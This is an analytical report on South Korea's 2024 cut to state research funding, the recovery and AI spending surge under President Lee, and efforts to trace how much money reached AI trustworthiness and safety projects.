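# South Korea's 2024 research budget cut, the AI spending surge that followed, and the share that reached AI safety

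## The budget figures and the bodies that spend the money

South Korea's central government funds research and development from a national budget that the National Assembly passes each December for the next calendar year. In 2024, under President Yoon Suk-yeol, the research part of that budget shrank to 26.5 trillion won. Under his successor, Lee Jae Myung, spending on artificial intelligence roughly tripled in one year, to 9.9 trillion won in 2026, much of it for computing chips. A far smaller amount pays for research into whether AI systems are safe and trustworthy, and no headline total lists it separately. To work out how the cut and the surge affected this research, one has to start from figures that ministries define in different ways and that change during the year.

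Korean documents count money in *eok* (100 million won) and *jo* (a trillion won), so a line of 152 eok is 15.2 billion won. The won traded at 1,321.3 to the dollar on the afternoon of 3 December 2026, according to The Korea Herald's *S. Korean won hits 26-month high against US dollar* (2026), which makes a trillion won about $757 million. Dollar figures are a poor guide to growth because the exchange rate changes. *Gov't bets big on AI, chips for 2027 budget* (Jun, 2026) converted the whole government's September proposal of nearly 821 trillion won into $599 billion. Three months later, The Korea Times' *National Assembly passes record 825 trillion won budget for 2027* (2026) put the final version at $621.4 billion, a rise of almost 4 percent in dollars but half a percent in won.

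### From proposal to final budget

The cabinet approves a budget proposal around the start of September, and it approved the 2027 proposal on 1 September 2026. In October the Assembly audits the ministries, and its members can demand project-level figures that rarely appear in press releases. Its committees then review the proposal. The constitution sets 2 December as the deadline for passing it, but the Assembly often misses that date. According to 이 (2026), *825조 규모 내년도 예산안, 국회 본회의 통과…역대 최대 순증*, the vote on 2 December 2026 was only the fourth on time since a rule began sending the bill to the floor automatically.

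The Assembly's vote can change single programmes substantially even when the total barely moves. Lawmakers cut 6.2 trillion won from the government's 2027 budget proposal and added 10.3 trillion (Oh, 2026, *2027 budget of KRW 825T approved, targets help in everyday living*). The result was a net increase of 4.1 trillion won, and the first time in five years that the Assembly had raised total spending above the government's proposal (박, 2026, *'사상 최대' 825조원 내년 예산안 국회 통과…정부안보다 4.1조 순증*).

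Once the year has begun, the government may ask the Assembly for a supplementary budget, which adds to the enacted budget or moves money within it. The same year can therefore have three correct figures: the cabinet's proposal, the budget the Assembly enacted, and the budget as changed by a supplementary one.

For example, the 2027 budget growth of the Ministry of Science and ICT (from here on, the science ministry) depends on which figure is used. The ministry's proposed budget was 29.6476 trillion won. *과기정통부 내년 예산 29.7조 확정...AI에 9.4조 투입* (박, 2026), an article on the news site ZDNet Korea, reports an enacted budget of 29.729 trillion won. Articles and press releases compare these figures with 23.8204 trillion won for 2026, which comes from a supplementary budget. On that basis, the proposed budget is an increase of 24.5 percent and the enacted budget an increase of 24.8 percent. If the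 Assembly passes a supplementary budget during 2027, the growth rate will change again.

In the same vote, the Assembly cut about 75 billion won from the government's request of 39.5 trillion won for research across all ministries, leaving 39.4 trillion after rounding, as 정 (2026) reported in *내년 정부 연구개발(R&D) 예산, 39조4000억 확정*. The science ministry's own budget still gained from the Assembly's changes.

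Spending can change even after a budget is enacted. The science ministry's 2027 budget includes 8.3 trillion won from the new Future Fund, which collects extra tax revenue from the semiconductor boom. Under a deal between the two main parties, the government may adjust up to 20 percent of the fund's spending without asking the Assembly again. The government had wanted to keep that limit at 30 percent.

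The percentages need more care than the amounts they are calculated from. Money Today's *'AI Budget Plan' Drafted by Government* gives 18.5 percent as the growth of the science ministry's whole budget in the 2027 proposal, but that is the growth of its research spending, which rises from 11.9 to 14.1 trillion won. The whole budget grows by 24.5 percent. The ministry's AI spending has two published growth rates for the same pair of years, 84.3 and 84.9 percent. The lower rate comes from dividing the rounded figures, 9.4 by 5.1. Recomputing from the unrounded won amounts resolves most discrepancies of this kind.

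### Totals that sit inside one another, and totals that only overlap

The *national research budget* is the broadest research figure and covers all central government spending on research and development. Most of it is the *major research budget*, which an office inside the science ministry divides among the ministries. The remainder, which officials call general research, includes the humanities and social sciences, and the budget ministry sets it directly. In the 2027 proposal, the major research budget was 33.8 trillion won of the 39.5 trillion total (정, 2026, *내년 정부 R&D 예산 39조5000억, 올해보다 11.2%↑*).

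Press reports often use "the R&D budget" to mean either the total government research budget, which was 26.5 trillion won in 2024, or the major research budget, which was 21.9 trillion. The choice also affects the apparent size of the cut. A table in the University of Seoul's *2026년도 정부 주요 R&D 예산(안) 발표* shows the total falling by 9.4 percent and the major research budget by 11.3 percent. The earliest figures for the 2024 cut referred to the major research budget.

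The science ministry allocates the whole major research budget, but its own research spending in the 2027 proposal is 14.1 trillion won, 36 percent of the national research budget. Other ministries spend the rest. In the 2026 proposal, for instance, the trade and industry ministry had 6.16 trillion won for research and the health ministry had 1.12 trillion. Research makes up a little under half of the science ministry's total planned spending for 2027.

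The *government-wide AI budget* is what all ministries spend on AI, whether or not it goes to research. For 2026 it is 9.9 trillion won. According to Digital Today's report on a briefing of 5 March 2026, 51 percent goes to the science ministry, 17 percent to the trade ministry, 9 percent to the ministry for small businesses and startups, and the rest to other bodies. The science ministry's part is the *ministry AI budget*, which was 5.1 trillion won in 2026. The 2027 proposal would raise it to 9.4211 trillion won, or 57 percent of that year's government-wide total.

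| Total | What it covers | 2026, trillion won | 2027, trillion won |
|---|---|---|---|
| National research budget | Research by all ministries | 35.5 | 39.4 (enacted) |
| Major research budget | The part that the science ministry allocates | 30.3 | 33.8 (proposal) |
| Science ministry budget | All the ministry's spending | 23.8 (supplementary) | 29.7 (enacted) |
| Science ministry research | The ministry's own research spending | 11.9 | 14.1 (proposal) |
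| Government-wide AI budget | AI spending by all ministries, research or not | 9.9 | about 16.5 (proposal; worked out from the 57 percent share) |
| Ministry AI budget | The science ministry's part of the AI total | 5.1 | 9.4 (enacted) |

Much of the AI budget is not part of the research budget. 서 (2026), in *과기정통부 내년 AI에 9.4조 투입…'베라루빈' 1만장 확보에 3.85조*, breaks the proposed ministry AI budget into 5.5937 trillion won for top-level models and technology, 1.8611 trillion for AI services, 1.1707 trillion for what the ministry calls an inclusive AI society, and 795.6 billion for data centres, robotics and chips. The first category includes 3.85 trillion won to buy about 10,000 of Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips, which is 41 percent of the ministry AI budget. The services category includes 250 billion won for a free chatbot and public AI agents for the whole population, part of which will rent roughly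 2,000 more chips.

The AI budgets also include subsidies for adoption. The government-wide AI budget for 2026 included vouchers for smaller software companies and a 600 billion won scheme, run across ten ministries and agencies, to bring AI products to market quickly. The science ministry's proposed 2027 budget includes a 106.4 billion won programme for digital services in villages (장, 2026, *과기정통부, 내년 AI 예산 85% 증액…9.4조 투입해 모델·산업·국민 AI 키운다*).

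The research and AI budgets overlap, but neither contains the other. The enacted national research budget for 2027 includes 4.0 trillion won for AI, which would be roughly a quarter of the government-wide AI budget of about 16.5 trillion won. The true overlap may be somewhat larger, because the research budget classifies semiconductors as a separate field, while the ministry AI budget includes the development of AI chips. The two totals cannot be added together, and a percentage of one is a poor guide to the other.

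Three different figures for the government's "three megaprojects" (semiconductors, AI data centres, and *physical AI*, meaning AI for robots and other machines) in the 2027 proposal circulated on the same day under the same name. Jun's figure of 21.3 trillion won is for the government as a whole. The research money for the same projects is 5.8 trillion won, and the science ministry's line within its AI budget is 0.8 trillion won.

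### Who decides, and who pays researchers

Two ministries share control of the research budget. The science ministry allocates the major research budget and runs the largest programmes itself. The Ministry of Planning and Budget then assembles the proposal for the whole government. It took over that work in January 2026 from the Ministry of Economy and Finance, which is the ministry named in documents on the 2024 cut. The National AI Strategy Committee, which the president chairs, coordinates AI policy across ministries and published the 9.9 trillion won total for 2026.

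Most researchers never deal with any of these and get their money through agencies. The Institute of Information and Communications Technology Planning and Evaluation (IITP) awards the science ministry's grants for research on information technology, including AI. The National Research Foundation (NRF) supports basic research, mainly in universities, and handles the ministry's grants to individual scientists. The 2027 proposal includes 2.4421 trillion won for about 18,000 of these projects, according to 박 (2026), in *과기정통부 내년 예산 29.6조…AI 9.4조원 '84.3% 증액'*. The National Information Society Agency (NIA) works on data and digital infrastructure rather than science. In 2026, for example, it has 10 billion won to build the infrastructure for a programme on AI agents.

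The Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute (ETRI) does research itself. It is one of 23 public institutes that receive operating money from the science ministry through a common research council. The 2027 budget proposal raised that funding, which covers the institutes and the council, from 2.5613 trillion to 3.1476 trillion won. Institutes like ETRI also win project grants, so a budget cut can reduce their operating money, their grants, or both.

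The Korean AI Safety Institute, which evaluates the risks of AI systems, is part of ETRI. It opened in November 2024, and South Korea's general AI law, the AI Basic Act, gives it a legal basis. The Assembly passed the law on 26 December 2024, and it took effect in January 2026, according to the OECD's *인공지능안전연구소* (the institute's Korean name). Because the institute is not a separate body, a search for its funding has to include ETRI's accounts.

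### What trustworthiness and safety research mean

*Trustworthiness* research studies whether people can rely on a system in ordinary use, meaning that it treats groups fairly, protects personal data and gives reasons that a person can check. For example, a study might test whether a diagnostic model misses a disease more often in women than in men. *Safety* research is about serious harm, from misuse or from a system acting against its operators' intentions. In *red-teaming*, for example, testers try to make a model do something dangerous, such as explain how to build a weapon, so that its developers can fix the problem before release.

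Korean policy documents do not separate AI safety from trustworthiness, so the word "safety" in a programme's name is not enough to tell which kind of work it funds. In 2024 the science ministry and KISTEP, a state institute that evaluates research policy, assessed the social effects of what they called "Safe and Trustworthy AI". Expert panels looked at AI in healthcare, humanoid robots and brain technology, and the organisers surveyed 125 experts and 1,000 citizens. The OECD summary lists privacy, algorithmic bias and liability for accidents among the concerns, which are mostly trustworthiness questions in the sense above.

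This report counts safety and trust spending together because that is easier than separating them. The *safety and trust budget* means the science ministry's AI spending on safety evaluation, red-teaming, responses to deepfakes (faked images, video or audio of real people), and ethics and impact assessment. The *performance and infrastructure budget* means its AI spending on model development, computing and data. Some budget lines do not fit neatly into either category, and analysts disagree about what should count, especially cybersecurity.

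The ministry's headings do not follow this division. Its proposed AI budget for 2027 lists 15.2 billion won for AI safety technology development in the same block as the chip purchases. A separate line of 7 billion won for technology against deepfake crime appears under regional development and social problems, outside the 9.4 trillion won AI budget, so anyone who searches only that budget will miss it.

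## What the 2024 cut removed, and when it was restored

On 28 June 2023, at a meeting on national finances, President Yoon told the science minister, Lee Jong-ho, to reconsider state-funded research from scratch. Yoon coined the term "R&D cartel" for groups that, in his view, protected their own interests in how research money was distributed. The order was a surprise because Yoon had previously stressed the importance of science to the country's future. The science ministry withdrew its first version of the 2024 research budget and asked the public institutes to plan for less. The institutes offered cuts of around 20 percent despite protests from their staff, according to *Concerns grow over gov't plan to cut R&D budget* (Park, 2023).

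In August the ministry emailed the institutes about the planned cuts. ETRI was to get 29 percent less funding, the Korea Institute of Science and Technology 23 percent less, and the institutes for chemical technology and for scientific information 28 percent less. Four state science universities, including KAIST, faced cuts of around 10 percent, and some scientists' associations stood to lose up to 70 percent of their state support.

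On 22 August 2023 the ministry announced a new plan to cut the major research budget by 13.9 percent, from 24.9 to 21.5 trillion won. A week later the government published its proposal for the whole national research budget, 25.9152 trillion won, which was 16.6 percent below 2023. Members of the Democratic Party, which was then in opposition but held a majority in the National Assembly, attacked the plan. On 21 December the Assembly passed a budget of 26.5 trillion won, 621.7 billion more than the proposal but still below 2023, as reported in Asia Business Daily's *Next Year's National R&D Budget 26.5 Trillion Won* (2023). It was the first cut to the research budget in 33 years, according to Daum's *National Assembly approves historic 15% cut to R&D budget* (2023).

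### Why the published percentages differ

Sources put the cut at between 9.4 and 16.6 percent. They differ in whether they measure the national or the major research budget, whether they use the proposed or the enacted version, and how they count 2023.

| Published fall | What it measures | 2023, trillion won | 2024, trillion won | Working |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13.9% | Major research budget, August 2023 plan | 24.9 | 21.5 | 3.4 ÷ 24.9 = 13.7% |
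| 16.6% | National research budget, proposal | 31.08 | 25.92 | 5.16 ÷ 31.08 = 16.6% |
| 14.7% | National research budget, enacted | 31.1 | 26.5 | 4.6 ÷ 31.1 = 14.8% |
| 11.3% | Major research budget, enacted | about 24.7 (worked back from the percentage) | 21.9 | 2.8 ÷ 24.7 = 11.3% |
| 9.4% | National research budget, enacted, with 2023 recounted | 29.3 | 26.5 | 2.8 ÷ 29.3 = 9.6% |

The small mismatches in the last column come from rounding. For example, adding the Assembly's 621.7 billion won to the proposal gives 26.5369 trillion won, which is 9.4 percent below 29.3 trillion won.

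The 14.7 and 9.4 percent figures both describe the enacted budget and differ only because they use different totals for 2023. The government originally counted 31.1 trillion won of research spending for that year. It later applied international standards and moved some education and other spending out of the research category, which reduced the total to 29.3 trillion, according to Asia Business Daily's *Next Year's R&D Budget 29.7 Trillion Won* (2024). The science ministry had already put the reclassified amount at 1.8 trillion won in August 2023. Of the 4.6 trillion won by which the research budget appeared to shrink, 1.8 trillion (39 percent) was reclassified and 2.8 trillion was a real cut in research spending.

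The same correction reduces the proposed cut from 5.2 trillion won to 3.4 trillion. Asia Business Daily's *Ministry of Science and ICT's Budget for Next Year 18.3 Trillion Won* (2023) reports this as a 0.9 percent cut, almost certainly a misprint for 10.9. Even 10.9 percent is too low, because it is the corrected cut divided by the uncorrected base. Dividing by the corrected base of 29.3 trillion won gives 11.6 percent.

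Within rounding, the whole real reduction of 2.8 trillion won came out of the major research budget. General research, the rest of the national total, was about 4.6 trillion won in 2023 by the new count (6.2 trillion by the old one) and still 4.6 trillion in 2024.

The science ministry's total budget shows little of the research cut. It fell by only 1.6 percent in 2024, to 18.5625 trillion won, partly because the ministry also runs the postal service. The proposed budget raised postal spending by 800 billion won because of higher interest rates, while it cut the ministry's research spending from 9.8 trillion won to around 8 trillion.

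### How the reductions reached projects

The August 2023 plan merged or ended 108 research projects. The ministry's English announcement, MSIT (2023), describes the targets as underperforming projects and schemes that resembled business subsidies, including some that had funded small and medium-sized companies without proper evaluation. The ministry also trimmed fields whose budgets had grown quickly in response to short-term problems, including infectious diseases as well as industrial materials and parts.

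The plan required evaluators to start ranking projects against one another, and the ministry would restructure the bottom 20 percent, however good those projects were. Asia Business Daily's *Next Year's National R&D Budget Cut by 3.4 Trillion Won* (2023) predicted controversy over this rule, since researchers had been asking for stable, long-term support with more freedom. A new inspection team would also review spending on projects that had performed poorly or that the Assembly had criticised, and could recommend less money for them the following year.

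Most researchers experienced the cut as a reduction to a grant they already held. Korean research grants usually run for several years but are funded from each year's budget, so the government can reduce a project's funding partway through. The budget proposal would have cut ongoing projects by about 25 percent. The Assembly added 143 billion won for them, and the ministry said in December that this had reduced the cut to around 10 percent.

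The August plan allocated 2.1 trillion won to the public institutes, 10.8 percent less than in 2023. The ministry raised their funding for salaries and running costs by 0.2 percent, so the reduction fell on research itself. This helps explain how ETRI could face a 29 percent cut in project funding when the average cut for all institutes was much smaller. In *R&D 예산이 삭감됐다는데… 무슨 일이야?*, the data newsletter 마부뉴스 compared 49 state institutes and found that the proposal cut funding for 41 of them. The other eight all belonged to the council for economics and the humanities, so the proposal cut funding for all 25 science and technology institutes. The Assembly later returned 38.8 billion won to the institutes.

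The August plan cut basic research by 6.2 percent, to 2.4 trillion won, but the Assembly restored 207.8 billion, and the final figure of 2.63 trillion was 40 billion higher than in 2023. Many basic researchers still lost funding because the mix of grants had changed. The government increased its support for outstanding junior researchers by 45 percent, to 314.2 billion won, and the final budget added 45 billion for new groups of postdoctoral researchers. But the government abolished a long-standing scheme of small grants for individual scientists, which had paid roughly 51 million won per project in 2023.

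### What laboratories lost

The fullest count of the cut's effects came from a task force that the science ministry set up in August 2025. Its results came up at the Assembly's audit on 20 October 2026. As 정 reported from the hearing, the survey covered 28 ministries and agencies and the 33,156 projects that were due to continue in 2024. The government cut funding for 23,155 of them, or 69.8 percent. Those projects lost 3.4847 trillion won in total, 32.7 percent of their funding, or an average of about 150 million won each.

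The national research budget's real fall was 2.8 trillion won. Projects already under way lost more than that, but the government was also starting new programmes and expanding others, which offset part of the loss.

The count is harder to reconcile with the ministry's December 2023 statement that running projects would be cut by around 10 percent. That statement appears alongside figures for basic research, so it may cover a narrower group. If the projects that were not cut were on average as large as those that were, running projects as a whole lost about 23 percent of their funding. The later count is the better evidence of what happened to laboratories, because it is based on individual projects after the money had gone out.

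Projects under the science ministry fared worst. The ministry cut funding for 11,642 of its 12,421 continuing projects, or 93.7 percent, and stopped only 73. A typical laboratory kept its project but had less money for it. The number of researchers taking part in the surveyed projects fell by 8,631, or 3.5 percent, to 241,226. Not all of these people lost their jobs, since a laboratory can drop someone from one project and keep them on another.

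Researchers' own accounts are similar. Four Korean scientists' groups surveyed 1,346 people working in science and engineering and published the results on 2 December 2026. According to *“R&D 예산 늘었지만” 청년과학자는 불안…‘삭감 후유증’ 여전* (구, 2026), 88.3 percent said the 2024 cut had affected their laboratory or project, and 66.4 percent called the effect considerable or worse. The second figure was 70.2 percent among people doing basic research on topics they chose themselves, even though total spending on such research had risen slightly. Laboratories narrowed their aims, bought less equipment and material, stopped hiring and went to fewer conferences. People hurt by the cut were probably more likely to answer, so the percentages may be too high for Korean science as a whole. But the official count found reductions in seven out of ten projects, so any overestimate cannot be large.

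Evidence that young scientists left because of the cut is weaker. At 25 science and technology institutes, 301 people resigned voluntarily in 2024 and 239 in 2025, according to 정 (2026), in *[2026 국감] 출연연 떠나는 30대 청년 인력, 이유는*. The drop is consistent with a bad year followed by a recovery, but without a figure for 2023 it does not show that the cut drove people out. Resignations among staff in their thirties or younger rose slightly from 80 in the first half of 2024 to 82 in the first half of 2025, then fell to 72 in the first half of 2026.

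Postdoctoral researchers mostly work on short contracts. In the survey, 52.5 percent of them said insecure jobs and incomes were still a problem in 2026, compared with 28.7 percent of professors and 26.8 percent of graduate students.

### The government's reasons and the scientists' reply

Ministers argued that the research budget had grown too fast to be spent well. Lee Jong-ho blamed reckless spending by former President Moon Jae-in's government. The finance minister, Choo Kyung-ho, told the Assembly that the budget had risen sharply without proper restructuring, and that about 70 percent of roughly 75,000 state-backed projects were small. He wanted to move the money to more ambitious, longer-term work, according to The Korea Times' *Finance minister calls for R&D budget restructuring to boost efficiency, innovation* (2023).

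The other explanation, given mainly by the government's critics, was weak tax revenue. *Gov't criticized for neglecting future growth by slashing R&D budget* (Park, 2023) reported that opposition parties called it the main reason for the cut. People familiar with the budget had told The Korea Times the same thing earlier in August. Ministers emphasized waste instead, but in January 2024 Joo Young-chang, a senior science ministry official, acknowledged that the country's finances were difficult.

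Scientists objected to the accusation as much as to the cut. An association of researchers at the national institutes asked the government to stop "persecuting diligent researchers" and treating them as culprits in a cartel. Unions warned that most institutes would struggle even to maintain their equipment. Cho Seung-rae, an opposition member of the Assembly, accused the ministry of ignoring laws and regulations when it drew up the budget. Researchers also thought Yoon's order to work more with foreign institutions was hasty.

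The official count partly supports the scientists. A government that had identified wasteful projects would probably close those and leave the others alone. The 108 merged or ended projects fit that description, but reducing 93.7 percent of the science ministry's continuing projects while stopping 73 looks much more like an effort to reach a lower total than a judgement about quality. Choo's figure does not establish waste either, since a small grant may be all that a mathematician or a two-person laboratory needs. The older budget may still have contained real waste, but this evidence suggests that the 2024 cut was a poor way to remove it.

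### AI in the same budget

AI was one of seven fields that the government protected. The August 2023 proposal raised AI research funding by 4.5 percent, from 705.1 to 737.1 billion won, with new money for generative AI and for training specialists in it, according to Asia Business Daily's *[2024 Budget] 5 Trillion Investment in National Strategic Technology R&D* (2023). Funding for cybersecurity was to rise by 14.5 percent and for quantum technology by 20.1 percent.

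The enacted budget gave AI 777.2 billion won, as reported in Asia Business Daily's *National Strategic Technology Budget Increased by 3.4 Trillion Won* (2024). This was 40.1 billion won more than proposed and 10.2 percent more than in 2023. (The article's headline is wrong; its text puts the increase for all strategic technologies at 300 billion won.) The proposed and enacted AI figures appear to use the same definition, since quantum technology is listed at 125.2 billion won in both budgets. AI's share of the national research budget rose from 2.4 to 2.9 percent, using the recounted base for 2023.

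AI researchers could still have lost funding. The state institutes' planned AI research budget for 2024 was 68.4 billion won, down about 28 percent from 95.2 billion, according to figures they gave Park Wan-joo, an independent member of the Assembly. The Korea Times' *Foreign media question Korea's capability in AI after R&D budget cuts* reported these figures from a forum where foreign correspondents questioned a vice minister, Park Yun-kyu, about the cut. The vice minister defended it as a response to inefficient spending and predicted that the budget would rebound in 2025 and 2026.

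The national AI budget line grew while AI work at public institutes was due to shrink. The institutes' figures predate the Assembly's changes, which returned a little money to the institutes, so the final cut may have been smaller. The effect on an AI project depended on whether it belonged to one of the new programmes or was already running, and whether a public institute was doing the work.

The proposal also set aside 1.2 trillion won to help private companies develop AI technologies and services, according to Daum's *Korean gov't to cut R&D budget by $3.8bn, expand AI, bio spending* (2023), which described the approach as "selection and focus". Some of this money may overlap with the research line, so adding the two amounts could double-count it.

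### The return to the 2023 level

Park Yun-kyu's prediction was right. The national research budget rose to 29.6 trillion won in 2025, and by 2027 it will be almost 50% larger than in 2024.

| Year | Proposal, trillion won | Enacted, trillion won | Enacted, compared with 29.3 trillion in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 25.9 | 26.5 | −9.4% |
| 2025 | 29.7 | 29.6 | +1% |
| 2026 | 35.3 | 35.5 | +21% |
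| 2027 | 39.5 | 39.4 | +34% |

In won, the 2025 research budget was about 300 billion higher than the 2023 budget, once the 2023 figure is recounted to exclude spending that the government reclassified. Measured against the original 2023 figure of 31.1 trillion won, the budget was still short in 2025 and did not recover until 2026. The recounted figure is the right base because the later budgets also exclude the reclassified spending.

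Adjusted for inflation, the research budget recovered in 2026. Opposition lawmakers calculated that the government's 2025 proposal was worth 4.2 percent less than the 2023 budget in real terms, which implies that prices had risen by about 5.8 percent in two years. If prices kept rising at that pace for a third year, the 2026 budget would have needed about 31.9 trillion won to match 2023. The Assembly enacted 35.5 trillion, which also exceeds the 33.8 trillion needed to match the original 2023 figure of 31.1 trillion.

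Much of the 2026 increase was due to the change of government. In June 2025, shortly after President Lee took office, the science ministry provisionally set the 2026 major research budget at 26.1 trillion won, up 5.1 percent, according to Asia Business Daily (2025). The new government's policy planning committee asked officials not to finalise that figure. The proposal that followed was 30.1 trillion won, up 21.4 percent.

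Many laboratories have not fully regained their funding, although the total research budget has recovered. In the survey that 구 reported, only 24.5 percent of researchers said their laboratory's 2026 funding was at or above its pre-cut level. Another 37.2 percent said they had recovered part of the loss. Respondents blamed lower grant success rates, tougher competition, and the concentration of money in certain fields. The 2025 proposal supports the last complaint. It added 1.7 trillion won for strategic technologies but 300 billion for basic research, so a laboratory outside the favoured fields could easily have missed the recovery.

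The small grants for individual scientists took longest to return, with no funding in 2024 or 2025. The 2026 proposal included 115 billion won to restore them, for about 2,000 projects. On 25 August 2026 the science ministry announced 2,496 new awards worth 152 billion won, covering these grants and two other types, with funding from 1 September. 정 reported that the restored grants average 55.86 million won, about 10 percent more than in 2023, and can last five years instead of three. At the inflation rate implied by the lawmakers' figure, most of that increase only offsets higher prices.

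The law still allows a future government to repeat the cut. A bill from July 2025 would require the government to "endeavour" to spend at least 5 percent of its total budget on research, with no penalty for falling short. The bill was still in committee in November 2026. The 2027 research budget, the largest so far, is about 4.8 percent of government spending. The science ministry has also agreed with other ministries not to reduce ongoing projects, but the agreement is not legally binding, according to 정 (2026), in *R&D 예산 삭감 '후폭풍'…방지대책 어디까지*.

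## Tracing the cut to trustworthiness and safety projects

The official count disclosed at the Assembly's audit includes no separate figure for AI safety or trustworthiness. To work one out, a researcher has to identify the relevant projects and compare what each was due to receive in 2024 with what it got. This is only partly possible at present, because universities and institutes name their projects and sometimes give a total value, but amounts for single years are much harder to find.

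### The method

1. List the projects on explainable, fair, robust or safe AI that were running in 2023, with their start and end dates.
2. For each project, find the amount planned for 2024 before the cut and the amount the laboratory received.
3. Sort the projects into five groups: cut, protected, ended on schedule, renamed or merged, and new in 2024.
4. Add up the losses and compare them with the losses of other AI projects and of research in general.

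Project titles are a better guide to safety work than programme names. One of the clearest safety projects of 2024, on detecting deepfakes, belongs to a programme for immersive content technology. Shin, Park and Park (2025), in *Optimizing R&D Budget Allocation through Exploration of Promising AI Areas*, counted 1,316 AI projects under 135 budget programmes in 2025, so one person could read every title in a few days. They also used software that turns text into numbers to measure how closely each programme's purpose matched national policy goals. The same technique could rank projects by their similarity to a description of safety research, though someone would still have to check the results.

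The second step requires the amount planned for 2024, because a comparison with 2023 can hide a cut. Suppose a grant was due to rise from 1 billion won in 2023 to 1.5 billion in 2024, but the laboratory received 1.2 billion. The grant grew by 20 percent but was 20 percent smaller than planned.

Annual project reports are one place to look for these amounts. ETRI's *2022년도 기본사업 세부(협약)과제 연차보고서*, for example, covers a six-year project on self-improving AI, which is not safety research. Its opening form lists 9.313 billion won for the first year and 9.58 billion for the second, out of a total of 47.053 billion. For a safety project, a form from early 2023 should list the amount planned for 2024, and a form from 2024 should list the revised amount.

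The third step is difficult mainly because a grant that ended around the time of the cut may not have ended because of it. A laboratory at the University of Seoul had an NRF grant on spurious bias, which occurs when a model relies on an accidental pattern in its data, such as recognising cows by the grass around them. The grant ran from June 2021 to February 2024. It ended in the year of the cut, but it had run for almost three years and had probably reached the end of its term.

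Seoul National University's Center for Trustworthy AI develops ways to measure whether AI systems meet legal and ethical standards. Its *Our Project* page dates the first phase of this work from 2022 to 2025, while its *Our Research* page ends it in 2024. Depending on which page is right, the phase either continued after the year of the cut or finished on schedule that year.

A project may also have failed to start for reasons other than the cut. The science ministry had meant to begin an AI development programme in 2023 but merged it into a five-year, 480 billion won project due to start in 2025, according to Daum's *S. Korea to invest $364 mn in AI-driven tech projects*. The ministry announced the merger on 1 June 2023, four weeks before President Yoon ordered the review of research spending.

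### The amounts by year

The table gives figures for the budget lines and projects most likely to have paid for trustworthiness and safety research. Most of the lines cover much more than safety.

| Billion won | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI research, all ministries | not found | 705.1 | 777.2 | 1,100 (plan) |
| AI research at state institutes | not found | 95.2 | 68.4 (plan) | not found |
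| Information technology research | not found | not found | about 1,170 (worked back from 2025) | 1,320 |
| Basic research, science ministry | 2,001.4 | 2,050.1 | 2,117.9 | not found |
| Basic research, education ministry | 547.4 | 538.4 | 514.7 | not found |
| KAIST explainable AI project (13 in total) | about 2.1 if paid evenly | about 2.7 if paid evenly | not found | not found |
| Deepfake detection project (4 in total) | none | none | 1.0 | not found |
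| Korean AI Safety Institute | none | none | not found | not found |

*IITP kicks off 2025 ICT R&D projects for AI, digital transformation* (The Korea Times, 2025) reported that total funding for information technology research rose 12.9 percent to 1.32 trillion won. Without a figure for 2023, this does not show whether the cut reduced funding for this research as a whole. The yearly budget of IITP's programme for human-centred AI core technology, an obvious place to look for safety grants, is also missing.

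### The direct route: a smaller safety grant

The largest single trustworthiness project in the table is at KAIST. The science ministry chose the university's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Center to build a "plug and play" platform of tools that developers can attach to an AI system to show how it reached a result. The grant was worth 13 billion won over 57 months. The project was scheduled to run from April 2022 to December 2026, according to a presentation by Choi, a KAIST researcher, so the budget cut came partway through. If paid evenly, the grant would have been about 2.7 billion won a year, or 0.4 percent of all state spending on AI research in 2023.

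The centre survived the cut and held a seven-day course in November 2024, with 16 sessions for researchers and people working in industry, according to KAIST XAI Research Center's *KAIST XAI Tutorial Series* (2024). Its funding may still have fallen, because the science ministry reduced almost all its continuing projects and stopped very few. If the centre lost 32.7 percent, the average for reduced projects across all ministries, it had roughly 900 million won less in 2024. This estimate assumes a typical cut, and the centre's actual payments could show that it lost more, less or nothing.

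ETRI worked on a project with the same dates, about AI that can judge how well it has learned a task and respond accordingly. This is close to trustworthiness research, since a system that recognises the limits of its competence can warn its users. ETRI's project page lists publications but no funding. The matching dates suggest that both projects were funded in the same round of grants. If so, one set of IITP accounts might answer the question for both.

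No project-level figure in the table shows a cut to a named safety or trustworthiness grant. But so many of the science ministry's projects lost funding that it is sensible to start by assuming most of the existing safety grants did too.

### The indirect routes: small grants, students and host institutes

Cuts to general research grants can also shrink safety research, even if no safety grant is cut. Much academic work on bias or robustness needs little more than a professor, a few students and some computing time, and a general grant for basic research can pay for it. For example, the NRF funded the University of Seoul's work on spurious bias. When the small grants for individual scientists ended, such projects lost one possible source of money.

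The basic research total does not show this kind of loss. *2024년도 과학기술분야 기초연구사업 설명회* (2024), a briefing for grant applicants, shows that the science ministry's part of the budget, which is the larger one, grew by 3.3 percent in 2024. The education ministry's part fell by 4.4 percent. It had already fallen by almost 2 percent in each of the two previous years, so the general research cut explains at most some of that decline. It is not known how many machine-learning researchers lost a small grant, or how many of them worked on trustworthiness.

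The official count and the scientists' survey both suggest that students were hurt when laboratories had less money for wages, but neither separates AI safety from other fields. A safety group could have lost students even if its own grant was not cut, because a professor often pays a student from several projects at once.

Host institutes provide the clearest evidence of an indirect loss. At the end of 2023, before the planned 29 percent cut to its project funding, ETRI had about 2,700 employees, around 1,900 of them researchers, and a research budget of $560 million, according to MWC Barcelona's *Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute*. ETRI's final 2024 budget is missing, so the actual cut may have been smaller.

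Some of ETRI's safety work depended on this general funding. The institute published 정 (2024), *AGI 안전 및 거버넌스 관행(practice)에 관한 국내외 전문가 인식 비교*, which compares Korean and foreign experts' views on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AI that could match people across most intellectual tasks). The questionnaire covered measures such as testing models for dangerous capabilities and pausing the training of dangerous models. ETRI paid for the study from an in-house project on technology policy and standards. A search for grants with "safety" in the title would miss this study, and a cut to the in-house project could have stopped it.

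ETRI also funds research at other institutions. In 2022 it paid for a University of Seoul project on explainable AI for estimating blood pressure. A cut to ETRI's budget can therefore affect a university laboratory that has no connection with ETRI's own safety staff.

The institutes recovered some of the money in 2025. The science ministry's plan raised their total budget by 11.8 percent and their main research projects by 21.8 percent, according to Asia Business Daily's *Next Year's Major R&D Budget Hits Record High of 24.8 Trillion Won*. A 21.8 percent increase after a 29 percent cut leaves a budget about 14 percent below where it began, so if ETRI lost the full planned amount in 2024 and then gained only the average increase, its project funding in 2025 was still well below the 2023 level.

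### What began during the cut

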